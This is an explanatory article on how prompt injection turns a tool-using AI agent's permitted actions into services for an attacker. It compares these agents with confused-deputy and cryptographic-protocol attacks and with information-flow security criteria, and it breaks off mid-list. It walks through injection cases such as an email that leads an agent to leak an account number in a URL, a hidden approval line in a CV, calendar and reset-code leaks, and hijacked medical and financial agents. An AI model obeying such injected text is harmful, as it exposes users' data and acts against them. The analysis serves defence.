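# How the Permitted Actions of AI Agents Can Serve an Attacker

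## Tool-using agents, permissions and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The program carries out the model's outputs as actions. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can open a mailbox, search a disk or book a meeting. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, defines it broadly to cover any system that pursues a user's goals with external tools.

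Whoever sets up an agent gives it permissions that determine which tools it may call and which data it may reach. These permissions give the user limited protection, because an attacker who can place instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, may obtain data, answers or authority from the agent while it stays within them. Analysts of cryptographic protocols face the same problem, and they call it an "unintended service" when a participant helps an attacker by following the rules.

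### The agent loop

The example from here on is an assistant with four tools. It may read the user's mail, search the user's files, create events in the user's calendar and fetch any page on the public web. It works through the user's accounts, so it can open any message or file the user can. Events can have guests, and the calendar service sends each guest an invitation. The assistant has no tool for sending mail, deleting files or paying for anything.

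A user might ask an agent to find the recent messages about a budget meeting, look up last year's figures and put the meeting in the calendar.

1. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, assembles the *context*, the text that the model receives as input. At the start this holds a system message from the developer, descriptions of the four tools and the user's request.
2. The model generates a continuation of that text. The continuation usually contains some reasoning and then a *tool call*, which is one request to one tool, with its arguments. Here it might be a mail search for the words "budget meeting".
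3. The harness passes the call to a *runtime monitor*, a trusted program that allows or denies each tool call.
4. If the monitor allows the call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context, in this case the full text of several messages. If the monitor denies it, the tool does not run and the context records the refusal.
5. The model generates again from the longer context. The cycle continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a stopping condition.

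*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the same cycle as alternating reasoning, action and observation. The monitor in step 3 can be as simple as a list of the tools the user has switched on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a more complex monitor, which records the run and can withdraw a tool partway through.

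The context grows with every turn. After one mail search, it contains text from the developer, the user and anyone who has written to the user, and the model's next call depends on all of it. *Plan-then-execute* agents, the kind that Dongol analyses, avoid this because a trusted planner fixes the list of tool calls from the user's request before the model reads anything untrusted. In the example assistant, the model chooses each call as it goes. This makes the assistant more flexible but puts it outside the scope of Dongol's proofs, which rely on comparison with a fixed plan.

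### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model may follow them as if its user had given them. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system to override what the developer wrote. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker, who has no access to the system, puts them in something that the agent will later retrieve. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model treats text that the recruiter supplied as data as an instruction.

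Agents mainly face indirect prompt injection, because much of their job is retrieving outside content. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text into the example assistant's context by sending an email, and anyone who runs a website can do so if the assistant fetches a page from it. Injected instructions can also come from the tools themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security examined open-source components between July and October 2026 and found injected instructions or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the suspicious servers that supply tools to agents.

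Before each turn, the harness joins everything in the context into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and labels each part as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these labels separate instructions from data. The labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the model processes a sentence from a stranger's email through the same mechanism as a sentence from the user.

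David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Parameterised queries reliably prevent that attack. The developer writes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the visitor's text, and the database engine never treats anything in the slot as a command. A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from data.

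Developers train models to give the system message and the user priority over retrieved text. This training helps, but models still don't always follow that priority. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the parts of a computer that conventional security relies on, such as the hardware rule that stops a processor from running data as code, which holds every time. If a safeguard makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the inputs on which it fails.

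A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise an issue in a software project, finds on the page that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. The user would probably welcome the second summary, even though text on a web page prompted it. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Both require judgement, and current agents have little reliable information about the source.

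Current models resist most attempts, though the rates vary widely with the model and the setting. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from July 2026 in which attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's February figures for the older Opus 4.6, relayed by VentureBeat, the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt when the model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on.

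### Authority and the confused deputy

Some injections will therefore succeed, and the agent's permissions then determine how much harm those injections do. Dongol's simplest example shows how little the permissions may prevent. A user, Alice, asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task does not need. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's server, with the account number as part of the address. If the model follows the instruction, the server receives the number with the request.

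Every step in this sequence is permitted, because Alice's agent may look up the account number, read mail and fetch pages. The monitor checks that the agent may make the call, but the call doesn't record who wanted it, so the monitor treats this fetch the same as one Alice wanted.

Computer scientists knew about this failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file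 and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, since some might be legitimate. A built-in list of sensitive files would require a new version of the compiler whenever another such file appeared. The code had been correct until somebody granted the licence.

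He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer who ran it and another from Tymshare, and its programmers could not specify which one a given write should use. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things that required authority.

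Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the underlying condition *ambient authority*, which they define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass. Unix file access works this way. A program that opens a file supplies the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. They define a *deputy* as a program that has to manage authority from several sources, and a *confused deputy* as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately.

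The example assistant has ambient authority in this sense. A call to its file search contains only the tool's name and some search words. The file service grants access based on the user's account, whether the search words trace back to the user's request or to a stranger's email.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not direct output to the billing file without a capability for that file too. This remedy only partly works for agents. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics and debugging output for separate purposes, and its programmers knew which authority they meant to use for each. In an agent, one model composes every call from one mixed context, so it may use a valid capability on behalf of the wrong person. Capabilities still help by making it practical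 to grant narrow access. For example, an assistant that holds a token for only one folder cannot search the others.

David C reaches a similar view, calling language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model. He advises them to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. That assumption is prudent, but it often overstates what the attacker gets. For example, an attacker who induces an agent to search the user's files does not see the results unless a further action sends them to the attacker.

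Christodorescu and colleagues show why narrowing permissions to the task is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check that list against the code. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the permissions it needs depend on that task. To post a comment on one issue in a software project, an agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change, and by then the context may already contain text from strangers. Working out the new permissions from that context would let those strangers influence them. Clearing the context first is safer, but the agent then loses what it has learned. A general-purpose assistant can avoid the problem by holding enough permissions for all its likely tasks,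 but it will then hold more than any one of them requires.

### Three kinds of action

Much of the literature calls any action caused by a prompt injection "unauthorised". Hofer and colleagues, for instance, use the word for tool calls that serve the attacker's objective rather than the user's intent, whether or not the agent's permissions allow them. This usage is reasonable, but it groups together cases that need different remedies.

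*An action outside the agent's permissions* is one that the monitor should deny. If an email tells the example assistant to delete the user's files, the attempt fails because the assistant has no tool for deleting files. If such an action succeeds, the monitor has a bug or someone has misconfigured an account, and that error needs to be fixed.

*A permitted action that the user did not want* passes a monitor that is working properly. The fetch that leaked Alice's account number is an example. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such an action can also occur without an attacker, when an agent misreads a harmless request. Correcting the monitor's code does not help in either case, because the monitor applied its rules as written. The remedy is to change either the rules or what the model reads before it acts.

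*A permitted action that the user wanted and that also helps an attacker* can happen without an injection. Suppose the user tells the example assistant to book a half-hour slot for anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker sends an ordinary request, receives an invitation and learns from it when the user is free. The assistant has done what the user asked, and a rule that blocked the invitation would also block the task.

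Even a single message can be hard to classify as wanted or unwanted. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email instructs the agent to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the agent complies. Alice never authorised that reply, but the attacker could have got the same information with a genuine meeting request. The reply is a security failure if the test is whether the agent obeyed Alice, but not if the test is whether the injection gained the attacker anything extra.

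## Unintended services in cryptographic protocols

A cryptographic protocol is a short, fixed exchange of messages in which the parties use encryption to prove who they are or agree on a secret key. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* notes that a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known protocols years after publication. Some of these bugs let an attacker succeed without breaking the encryption, even when every honest party follows the rules. An AI agent fails in a similar way when its permitted actions serve an attacker, but a protocol is small enough for analysts to trace each step.

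### The Dolev-Yao attacker

Most work on these failures builds on the attacker model in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). The attacker can obtain, alter or replay any message on the network. The attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with other users and whom they may contact in good faith. In *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Protocols*, Meadows (1995) concludes that an analyst may therefore treat every message an honest user sends as going to the attacker and every message they receive as coming from the attacker, which makes the whole system "a machine used by the intruder to generate words".

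In the model, the attacker controls the network but cannot break the encryption. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message for that user, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. Dolev and Yao also assume that the directory of public keys is correct and that users keep their private keys secret. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that no protocol could be secure without perfect encryption, and that analysts look for attacks that bypass the encryption. He adds that an attacker who can delete messages can always stop a protocol from finishing, so analysts try to prove only that it does nothing unsafe while it runs.

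In Dolev and Yao's first example, Anna sends Ben a secret, encrypted for him, and Ben confirms receipt by sending it back, encrypted for her. The sender's name is not encrypted. An attacker intercepts Anna's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it to Ben. Ben decrypts the secret, encrypts it for the attacker, who appears to be the sender, and sends it back "according to the protocol".

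Anna and Ben can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text. But Dolev and Yao show that adding another layer of encryption can make the protocol vulnerable again. In their third version, the sender encrypts the secret, adds a name and encrypts the result again, and the receiver replies in the same format. The attacker takes Ben's reply to Anna, adds their own name, encrypts the result for Anna and sends it to her as if the reply were their own secret. Anna decrypts it as the protocol requires and returns the contents, encrypted for the attacker. This removes one of the layers that protected the secret, and a second exchange with Anna removes the other.

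For protocols in which users only encrypt and decrypt, Dolev and Yao turned this into a mathematical test. They treat each reply that the rules oblige a user to give as an operation that the attacker can apply to any text. The attacker can also encrypt for anyone and decrypt with their own private key. The protocol is insecure if some sequence of these operations turns an intercepted message into the secret. Dolev and Yao proved that such a protocol is secure exactly when it meets two conditions:

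- The opening message includes a layer of encryption with the sender's or the receiver's public key.
- No user composes a reply by applying their own private key without also applying their own public key.

Ben breaks the second condition in the two-message example, because he decrypts with his own key and encrypts only with the sender's.

Meadows points out that this original model is too restricted for most protocols. It detects only failures of secrecy, and its participants cannot remember anything from one step to the next. Later analysts kept the model's attacker but gave participants memory and added ways to detect other kinds of failure. They need both additions to analyze the best-known attack of this kind, in which the victim mistakes one user for another and the honest helper checks a value that she remembers sending.

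### Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a public-key protocol that is meant to assure two users that they are talking to each other. The full version has seven messages, four of which are used to fetch public keys from a trusted server. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, assumes that the users already have the keys and studies the other three messages. The two users, Anna and Ben, each contribute a *nonce*, a random number generated for a single run. Anna's is Na and Ben's is Nb. The braces below show what each message contains.

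1. Anna sends Ben {Na, Anna}, encrypted for Ben.
2. Ben sends Anna {Na, Nb}, encrypted for Anna. Only Ben could have decrypted the first message, so when Na comes back Anna concludes that she has reached him.
3. Anna sends Ben {Nb}, encrypted for Ben. Only Anna could have decrypted the second message, so Ben concludes that he is talking to her.

Ben is right that Anna must have decrypted his message, but she may not have meant to talk to him. Lowe's attack exploits this, and it starts when Anna opens an ordinary session with a dishonest user.

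1. Anna sends the attacker {Na, Anna}, encrypted for the attacker.
2. The attacker decrypts this, encrypts the same contents for Ben and sends them to him under Anna's name.
3. Ben replies with {Na, Nb}, encrypted for Anna. The attacker intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. The attacker forwards the reply to Anna unchanged.
5. Anna is waiting for the attacker to return Na along with a new nonce, and this message has exactly that form. She decrypts it and sends back {Nb}, encrypted for the attacker.
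6. The attacker decrypts Nb, encrypts it for Ben and sends it to him. Ben accepts that he is talking to Anna.

Anna has followed every rule. Guttman, Thayer and colleagues (2002) observe in *Authentication Tests* that nobody has deceived her, since she meant to share the nonces with the attacker and did so. The attacker has deceived Ben, who believes that only he and Anna know the two nonces. Later messages may rely on them as proof of identity. If Ben is a bank, Lowe writes, the attacker could quote both nonces in an order to transfer £1000 out of Anna's account.

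Lowe describes the attacker as using Anna "as an oracle", meaning a party that answers questions the attacker cannot answer alone. The attacker holds a message that only Anna can read, and she turns part of it into a form the attacker can read.

The protocol had been in print for 17 years when the attack was published. To repair it, Ben adds his name to the second message, which becomes {Ben, Na, Nb}. When the attacker forwards this message, Anna rejects it because it contains Ben's name where she expects the attacker's. She still decrypts nonces and encrypts them again, but only for the party named in the message. A follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996), uses an automatic checker to show that the corrected protocol is secure in a small system, then proves that the result extends to systems of any size.

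### Guttman's definition and recipe

*Security Goals*, a set of lectures by Guttman (2001), calls what Anna does an *unintended service*. Once she starts a run with a partner, if anyone sends her Na and another value, encrypted for her, she must encrypt that other value for her partner and send it. The rules require this of whoever starts a run, although an attacker may be able to use the result.

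An unintended service is not in itself a flaw. Anna performs the same translation in every honest run, and Ben's assurance depends on it. *Authentication Tests and Disjoint Encryption* (Guttman, 2003) builds a design method on this dependence. A user sends out a fresh value and later receives it in a different encrypted form. If only the holder of a particular key could have made the change, that party must have taken part. This kind of authentication requires other parties to transform values, so a designer cannot remove every such service, but can ensure that only one honest action answers each challenge.

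Guttman's recipe for finding attacks by hand starts from a party who wants assurance about someone else:

1. Go through the messages that this party receives and discard those that anyone could have forged. Guttman calls these "junk".
2. List the unintended services that the protocol provides.
3. Ask whether those services are enough to forge the messages that remain.

In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, Ben receives two messages. Anyone can produce the first, since it contains only a nonce and a name, encrypted with a public key. Ben therefore relies entirely on getting Nb back in the second message to know that he is talking to Anna. The attacker has Nb only in a form encrypted for Anna, and uses her translation service to extract it.

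The recipe also works on a protocol with no secrets to steal. Guttman applies it to one that a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) once considered, in which the parties prove their identities with digital signatures. Anna sends Ben her name and a nonce, both unsigned. Ben signs a message containing his own nonce, Anna's nonce and Anna's name. Anna then signs a message containing a new nonce, Ben's nonce and Ben's name.

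Anna's opening message is unsigned, so Ben relies entirely on her signature at the end. The attacker needs a message signed by Anna that contains any nonce, Ben's nonce and Ben's name. Anna signs messages of this form both when she starts a conversation and when she answers one. The attacker contacts Ben as Anna and receives his nonce, then contacts Anna as Ben and presents the same nonce. Anna signs her reply, and the attacker passes it to Ben, who concludes that Anna has started a session with him. The Canadian representatives on the committee discovered this attack. Guttman and colleagues repair the protocol by leaving the new nonce out of the text that Anna signs at the end, so that starting and answering a conversation no longer produce signatures of the same form.

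Guttman sorts unintended services into four types:

| Service | What the honest party does with a value the attacker supplies |
|---|---|
| Signature | Signs a message that contains it |
| Encryption | Encrypts a message that contains it |
| Decryption | Decrypts it and sends the contents unencrypted |
| Translation | Receives it under one key and sends it out under another |

He knew of no actual protocol with a decryption service and presumed that the danger is too obvious for designers to miss. Anna's translation gives the attacker the same benefit, because she encrypts the result with the attacker's key. The list of unintended services for any one protocol is short, but Guttman and colleagues warn that running several protocols on the same network can add to it.

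### Mapping a network through its routers

In the same lectures, Guttman describes a case that involves no cryptography. He presents it as a network traffic filtering problem, but it fits his definition of an unintended service.

When a router cannot deliver a packet, it can return a "destination unreachable" message to the sender. Most firewalls let these messages through because networks need them to work well. In Guttman's example, an attacker sends unsolicited "destination unreachable" messages to addresses inside an organisation. If an address is unused, a nearby router replies that the destination is unreachable, and the reply carries the router's own address. The attacker learns from these replies which addresses are unused and which router serves each one. If no reply comes, the attacker infers that the address is in use. The attacker can thus map the network using replies that the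 routers are designed to send.

Blocking all such messages would stop the mapping but also remove a useful function, so Guttman looks for the narrowest rule that works. Administrators could discard only the incoming probes sent to unused addresses, since only those produce a reply, but they must know which addresses are unused when they configure the router. Alternatively, they could discard the outgoing replies. This rule is less selective because a reply carries the router's address as its source, so administrators cannot filter replies based on which addresses are in use.

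Guttman states the goal as a condition on both a packet's path and its contents. A "destination unreachable" message addressed to the protected area must not reach that area if it has been outside the organisation. No single router has information about a packet's whole path, so the administrators have to enforce the condition at several points, each with only local information. An AI agent's monitor has a similar limitation when it evaluates a tool call without information about whose text prompted it.

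### How far the comparison with agents goes

No published work on AI agents seems to use the term "unintended service", so the comparison here is new and extends Guttman's idea beyond what he claimed. The agent literature does have related terms. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) refers to "individually authorized tool use for an unauthorized purpose", and *From Thinker to Society* (2026) uses "tool abuse" for attacks that call harmless tools for a malicious purpose. Both terms classify an action by its purpose, whereas Guttman's classifies it by what the role obliges a party to do and what an attacker gains, which an analyst can work out before any attack.

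The comparison holds best in that the party helping the attacker is innocent in both cases. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the agent, its tools and the outside services are "benign and faithfully implemented", and that the attacker can only write content that the agent later retrieves. Anna is in the same position as the agent. She can read something that the attacker cannot, and she acts on messages without knowing where they originated. The assistant whose user has told it to offer a slot to anyone who asks matches Guttman's definition almost exactly, because its role requires the disclosure.

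The term "unintended service" is a looser fit for an agent that obeys an injected instruction. The protocol requires Anna to answer, but nobody told the assistant to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and its permissions allow the resulting call without requiring it. For agents, the term therefore has to cover what a role allows as well as what it requires.

A larger difference is that Anna accepts only one form of message, which she checks exactly, while an agent accepts any text. Lowe's repair works because Anna can compare two names and will reject every mismatch. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) extends the Dolev-Yao attacker to the protocols that connect agents with tools and with each other. It contrasts fixed-format data fields with the natural-language text that a tool returns, which the model interprets as part of its reasoning. Nobody can list all the texts that might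 lead an agent to make a given call. Adding the author's name to each text helps less than it helped Anna, because the model may ignore the name. A monitor can make exact comparisons, such as checking a guest's address against an approved list, but only on a tool call that the model has already composed.

An agent's tools may also be far more general than a protocol step. Anna's service re-encrypts one value for one partner, but a tool that fetches any web page can send out whatever text the agent puts in the address. What an attacker can get from that tool therefore depends on what the agent has read so far, and counting tools would greatly understate the number of services.

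Protocol participants are also more predictable than models. Anna always answers a message of the right form, whereas a model may ignore an injected instruction many times and then follow it. Analysts can handle this by assuming the worst. Dolev and Yao similarly counted a reply as available to the attacker even if it depended on a conversation that might never take place. Dongol, whose own analogy is with processors that execute instructions speculatively, lets the attacker choose which content the model obeys and when, with arguments computed from everything in the agent's memory. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol suite for communication between agents, goes further by combining the Dolev-Yao attacker with one who can control an agent's logic and issue arbitrary calls. Only the agent's private key and the component that signs with it are out of reach. Under that cautious assumption,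 every permission is a service the attacker can use, which doesn't help a designer decide which permissions matter most.

An injected adversary, who influences an agent only through content the agent reads, is weaker in one respect than a Dolev-Yao attacker. The Dolev-Yao attacker sees all traffic, and Anna sends Nb directly to them. The injected adversary sees only some of their effects on the agent. For instance, the results of an induced file search stay in the assistant's context until a further action sends them outside.

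*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptographic protocols have formal models, such as Dolev and Yao's, and that agents lack an equivalent. Dongol's framework now provides one for agents that follow a fixed plan. For an assistant that chooses each call as it goes, an analyst can still use Guttman's recipe informally, with some changes. An agent reads a lot of text that anyone could have written, and the analyst cannot discard it as junk, because forged text can trigger actions. When listing the services, the analyst has to record who can trigger each action and who can observe its result. The last step is to check whether those actions can give the attacker data or authority the attacker did not already have.

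## Telling unintended disclosure from intended disclosure

A list of what an agent can do for an attacker will include some disclosures that the user wants, such as the half-hour slot the assistant offers to anyone who asks. A security criterion for agents should allow these but rule out the fetch that sent Alice's account number to an attacker's server. The available criteria differ on which disclosures to allow.

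### Noninterference

The strictest criterion is *noninterference*, which requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. SRI, the research institute that developed the theory, describes it in terms of security domains, such as groups of users with different clearances. One domain does not interfere with another if its actions cannot affect what the other sees afterwards. The idea proved useful for military systems that hold data at several levels of classification.

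Sabelfeld and Sands explain in *Declassification* that programming-language researchers usually protect the contents of secret memory, while other work protects the fact that a secret action took place. To test whether a program protects its secret memory, an analyst runs it twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. The program fails if an observer could tell the two runs apart.

For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, the public inputs include the attacker's emails, and the attacker observes the agent's replies. Suppose a stranger asks to meet at three on Tuesday in two runs, and the user is free in one and busy in the other. The assistant accepts in the first run and declines in the second, so it fails the test even though it received no injection and did what the user asked. To pass, it would have to answer strangers' requests the same way whatever the calendar contained.

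Many useful programs fail for the same reason. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a password checker, which reveals information even when it refuses a login, because the person learns that the guess was wrong. A program that publishes the average salary from a confidential payroll also fails.

### Declassification

*Declassification* is the deliberate release of secret information. It weakens noninterference by adding a written policy that names what a program may release. In one form, *delimited release*, the designer marks expressions in the program as releasable, and the test compares only runs in which those expressions have the same values. For the salary program, the designer would mark the average. Two payrolls with the same average must look identical to an observer, so the program cannot reveal anyone's individual salary along with it.

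These policies are easy to get wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands describe one that lets a shop release up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. It limits how many digits the shop releases but not who chooses them, so an attacker can request different digits each time and assemble the whole number. Under delimited release, a policy that lets a program release an encrypted secret would also let it release the secret unencrypted if each secret has its own encrypted form. This is because delimited release restricts only which secrets an observer can distinguish, and an observer can already distinguish them by their encrypted forms.

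*Robust declassification* concerns who controls a release. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a system learn no more than one who only watches. The requirement would have caught the credit card attack, but it is too strict for the meeting assistant, because a stranger causes the release by asking for a meeting. Dongol notes that the assistant would meet it only if the designer explicitly endorsed the check for a meeting request.

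An agent's tasks also change from one request to the next. A policy for booking meetings does not cover sending travel dates to a hotel, so someone has to write another policy, and a general-purpose assistant may receive several such tasks in a morning. Dongol adds that a release policy describes what the agent may disclose but does not show how much of the disclosure an injection caused.

Broader rules mean fewer rules to write, but they fit individual tasks less well. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and checks the labels before important actions. One such rule stops an agent from emailing an outside address while its context contains an untrusted email. Applied strictly, that rule would also stop the meeting assistant from answering strangers. FIDES therefore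 includes a way to release selected data in restricted formats, which again requires someone to decide what the agent may release.

### Relative security

Dongol's PlanTERS framework, published as a preprint in November 2026, derives the policy from the task. It compares the real agent with a *reference agent*, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but uses a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

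To write this as a formula, let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the user's data. Let D(s₁, s₂) mean that the attacker can send some input that makes an agent's visible behaviour differ between the two values. The attacker sends the same input in both runs, so the difference must come from the data. Relative security then requires, for every s₁ and s₂:

D_real(s₁, s₂) ⇒ D_reference(s₁, s₂)

If the attacker can tell two secrets apart through the real agent, the attacker can also tell them apart through the reference agent, though possibly with a different input. Both agents start with the same memory and receive the same trusted data, so only the attacker's input may differ between them.

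Dongol and colleagues first developed this definition for *speculative execution*, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether the program needs them. Attacks such as Spectre extract secrets from the traces this leaves. In that setting, the reference is the same program executed in order, and the definition covers only the leaks that speculation adds.

Alice's email summariser fails relative security, just as it fails noninterference. An attacker can tell two possible account numbers apart by observing the real agent, which leaks the number when it obeys the injection, but not by observing the reference agent, whose plan sends the attacker nothing.

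The criteria give different results on *Meeting Reply*, where Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. In *Reset Code*, an extension of that case, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and the plan never sends the code to anyone.

| What the attacker's email contains | What the real agent sends | What the reference agent sends |
|---|---|---|
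| A genuine meeting request | The calendar | The calendar |
| An instruction to send the calendar, with no meeting request | The calendar | Nothing |
| An instruction to include the reset code | The reset code | Never the reset code |

In Meeting Reply, the instruction injected by email makes the real agent reveal which of two possible calendars Alice has. The reference agent ignores that email, but its reply to a genuine request would also reveal which one she has. Dongol therefore classifies the real agent as secure against this injection. The agent would fail a criterion that required the same email in both comparisons.

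In Reset Code, the analyst compares two runs with the same calendar and different codes. The real agent sends the code, so the attacker can tell the runs apart. No email makes the reference agent reveal the code, so the real agent is not relatively secure. The two codes, the email and the differing messages give developers a concrete test. Reset Code also shows that the favourable verdict on Meeting Reply covers only the injection Dongol modelled. Once the agent holds another secret, a different injection can leak it.

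### Objections to relative security

Alice never authorised the injected reply in Meeting Reply. Dongol acknowledges this but judges the agent by what the attacker gained, because counting every injection the agent obeys as a failure would put this reply in the same category as the theft of the reset code.

The defence is weaker when the task includes a check. In a case called Confirmation Reply, the agent sends the calendar only to someone who repeats the request. An injection in the second email makes the agent send it without the repetition, and the agent still passes, because the attacker could have repeated the request. This matters little here, but it could matter a great deal if the skipped check were a payment, as when an agent sells a report and an injection obtains it for free. Under Dongol's definition, the result then depends on how the analyst models the payment. The agent passes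 if it relies on a claim of payment in the buyer's email, because the attacker could have made that claim. If it relies on a trusted bank record, it fails, because the reference agent would see the same record of non-payment and withhold the report.

Relative security also does not account for how much an attacker learns at once. Dongol describes an agent that reads one guess from the attacker and replies whether it matches a secret. An injection then makes the agent send the whole secret. The definition accepts this disclosure because the attacker could have distinguished any two possible secrets by guessing one of them. Without the injection, though, the guess would have revealed only whether it was correct. Similarly, if an agent answers one question per run about one half-hour slot in a calendar, an injection could make it send the entire calendar in one message, and the disclosure would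 still satisfy the definition.

To handle such cases, Dongol defines a stricter version called *uniform* relative security. A fixed rule, which cannot depend on the secrets, translates the attacker's input to the real agent into an input to the reference agent. The reference agent's guess is therefore the same for every secret. If two secrets both differ from that guess, the reference agent gives the same reply for both, but the injected message lets the attacker tell them apart, so the guessing agent fails. Meeting Reply still passes because one genuine request obtains the whole calendar.

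Another difficulty is that a careless plan sets a low standard. If the plan sends strangers the full calendar when a single free slot would do, an injection that obtains the full calendar discloses nothing extra. Dongol addresses this with a theorem about *disclosure bounds*. If an analyst states the most that the task should reveal, such as the calendar and nothing else, and shows that the reference agent stays within that limit, then every relatively secure agent does too. The analyst can check the reference agent without considering injections, because it ignores them. Someone still has to write down what the task may reveal, much as in declassification, but the comparison between the two agents does not depend on it.

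A monitor that denies every call would make any agent relatively secure, because neither agent could send anything. Dongol therefore says developers must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

The definition does not cover *hijacking*, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without leaking data. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, includes two examples from tests of an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. In one, a medical agent ordered an unnecessary MRI scan. In the other, a financial agent inserted a fabricated claim that Tesla shares had no chance of falling. Both agents can be relatively secure under the definition if the attacker learns nothing about the user's data. Dongol treats hijacking as out of scope and points to separate criteria for integrity, which concern whether untrusted input can corrupt what a system does.

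The most restrictive condition is that the agent must follow a fixed plan. Without one, an analyst has no reference agent to compare with, so the definition excludes the example assistant and other agents whose model chooses every call. A fixed plan may contain branches, so an agent can send the calendar only if an email asks for a meeting. But branches are impractical for some tasks. Costa and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list to find out which tools it needs, and a planner would struggle to write out every possibility beforehand.

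Rerunning such an agent with the untrusted text weakened might provide a reference. AttriGuard, a defence Dongol describes, does this and blocks any call that does not recur. The rerun gives evidence about what caused a particular call, but it does not limit what the attacker can learn over a whole run.

The work is a preprint, and its evidence is mathematical. Dongol tests the definitions by reaching verdicts on 25 small agents, which are far simpler than complete applications. The general results include a proof that, under stated conditions, withdrawing certain tools when an agent first reads untrusted data makes every plan relatively secure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped generate the theorems and proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines. Their machine origin is a minor concern, because Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof, checked them all, and Dongol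 compared the paper's definitions and theorems with their Isabelle versions. Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions describe real agents or whether they capture what users mean by a leak, and the guessing example shows that the second question needs care.

### Criteria based on the user's intent

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) instead defines a safe action as one that accomplishes the user's intent, stays within the authority granted, and is "free of injected control". A monitor that denies every action fails this test because the agent accomplishes nothing. The injected reply in Meeting Reply also fails because a stranger's instruction caused it.

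Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a more detailed version with four conditions:

- *Task alignment*: the run as a whole pursues an objective that the user authorised.
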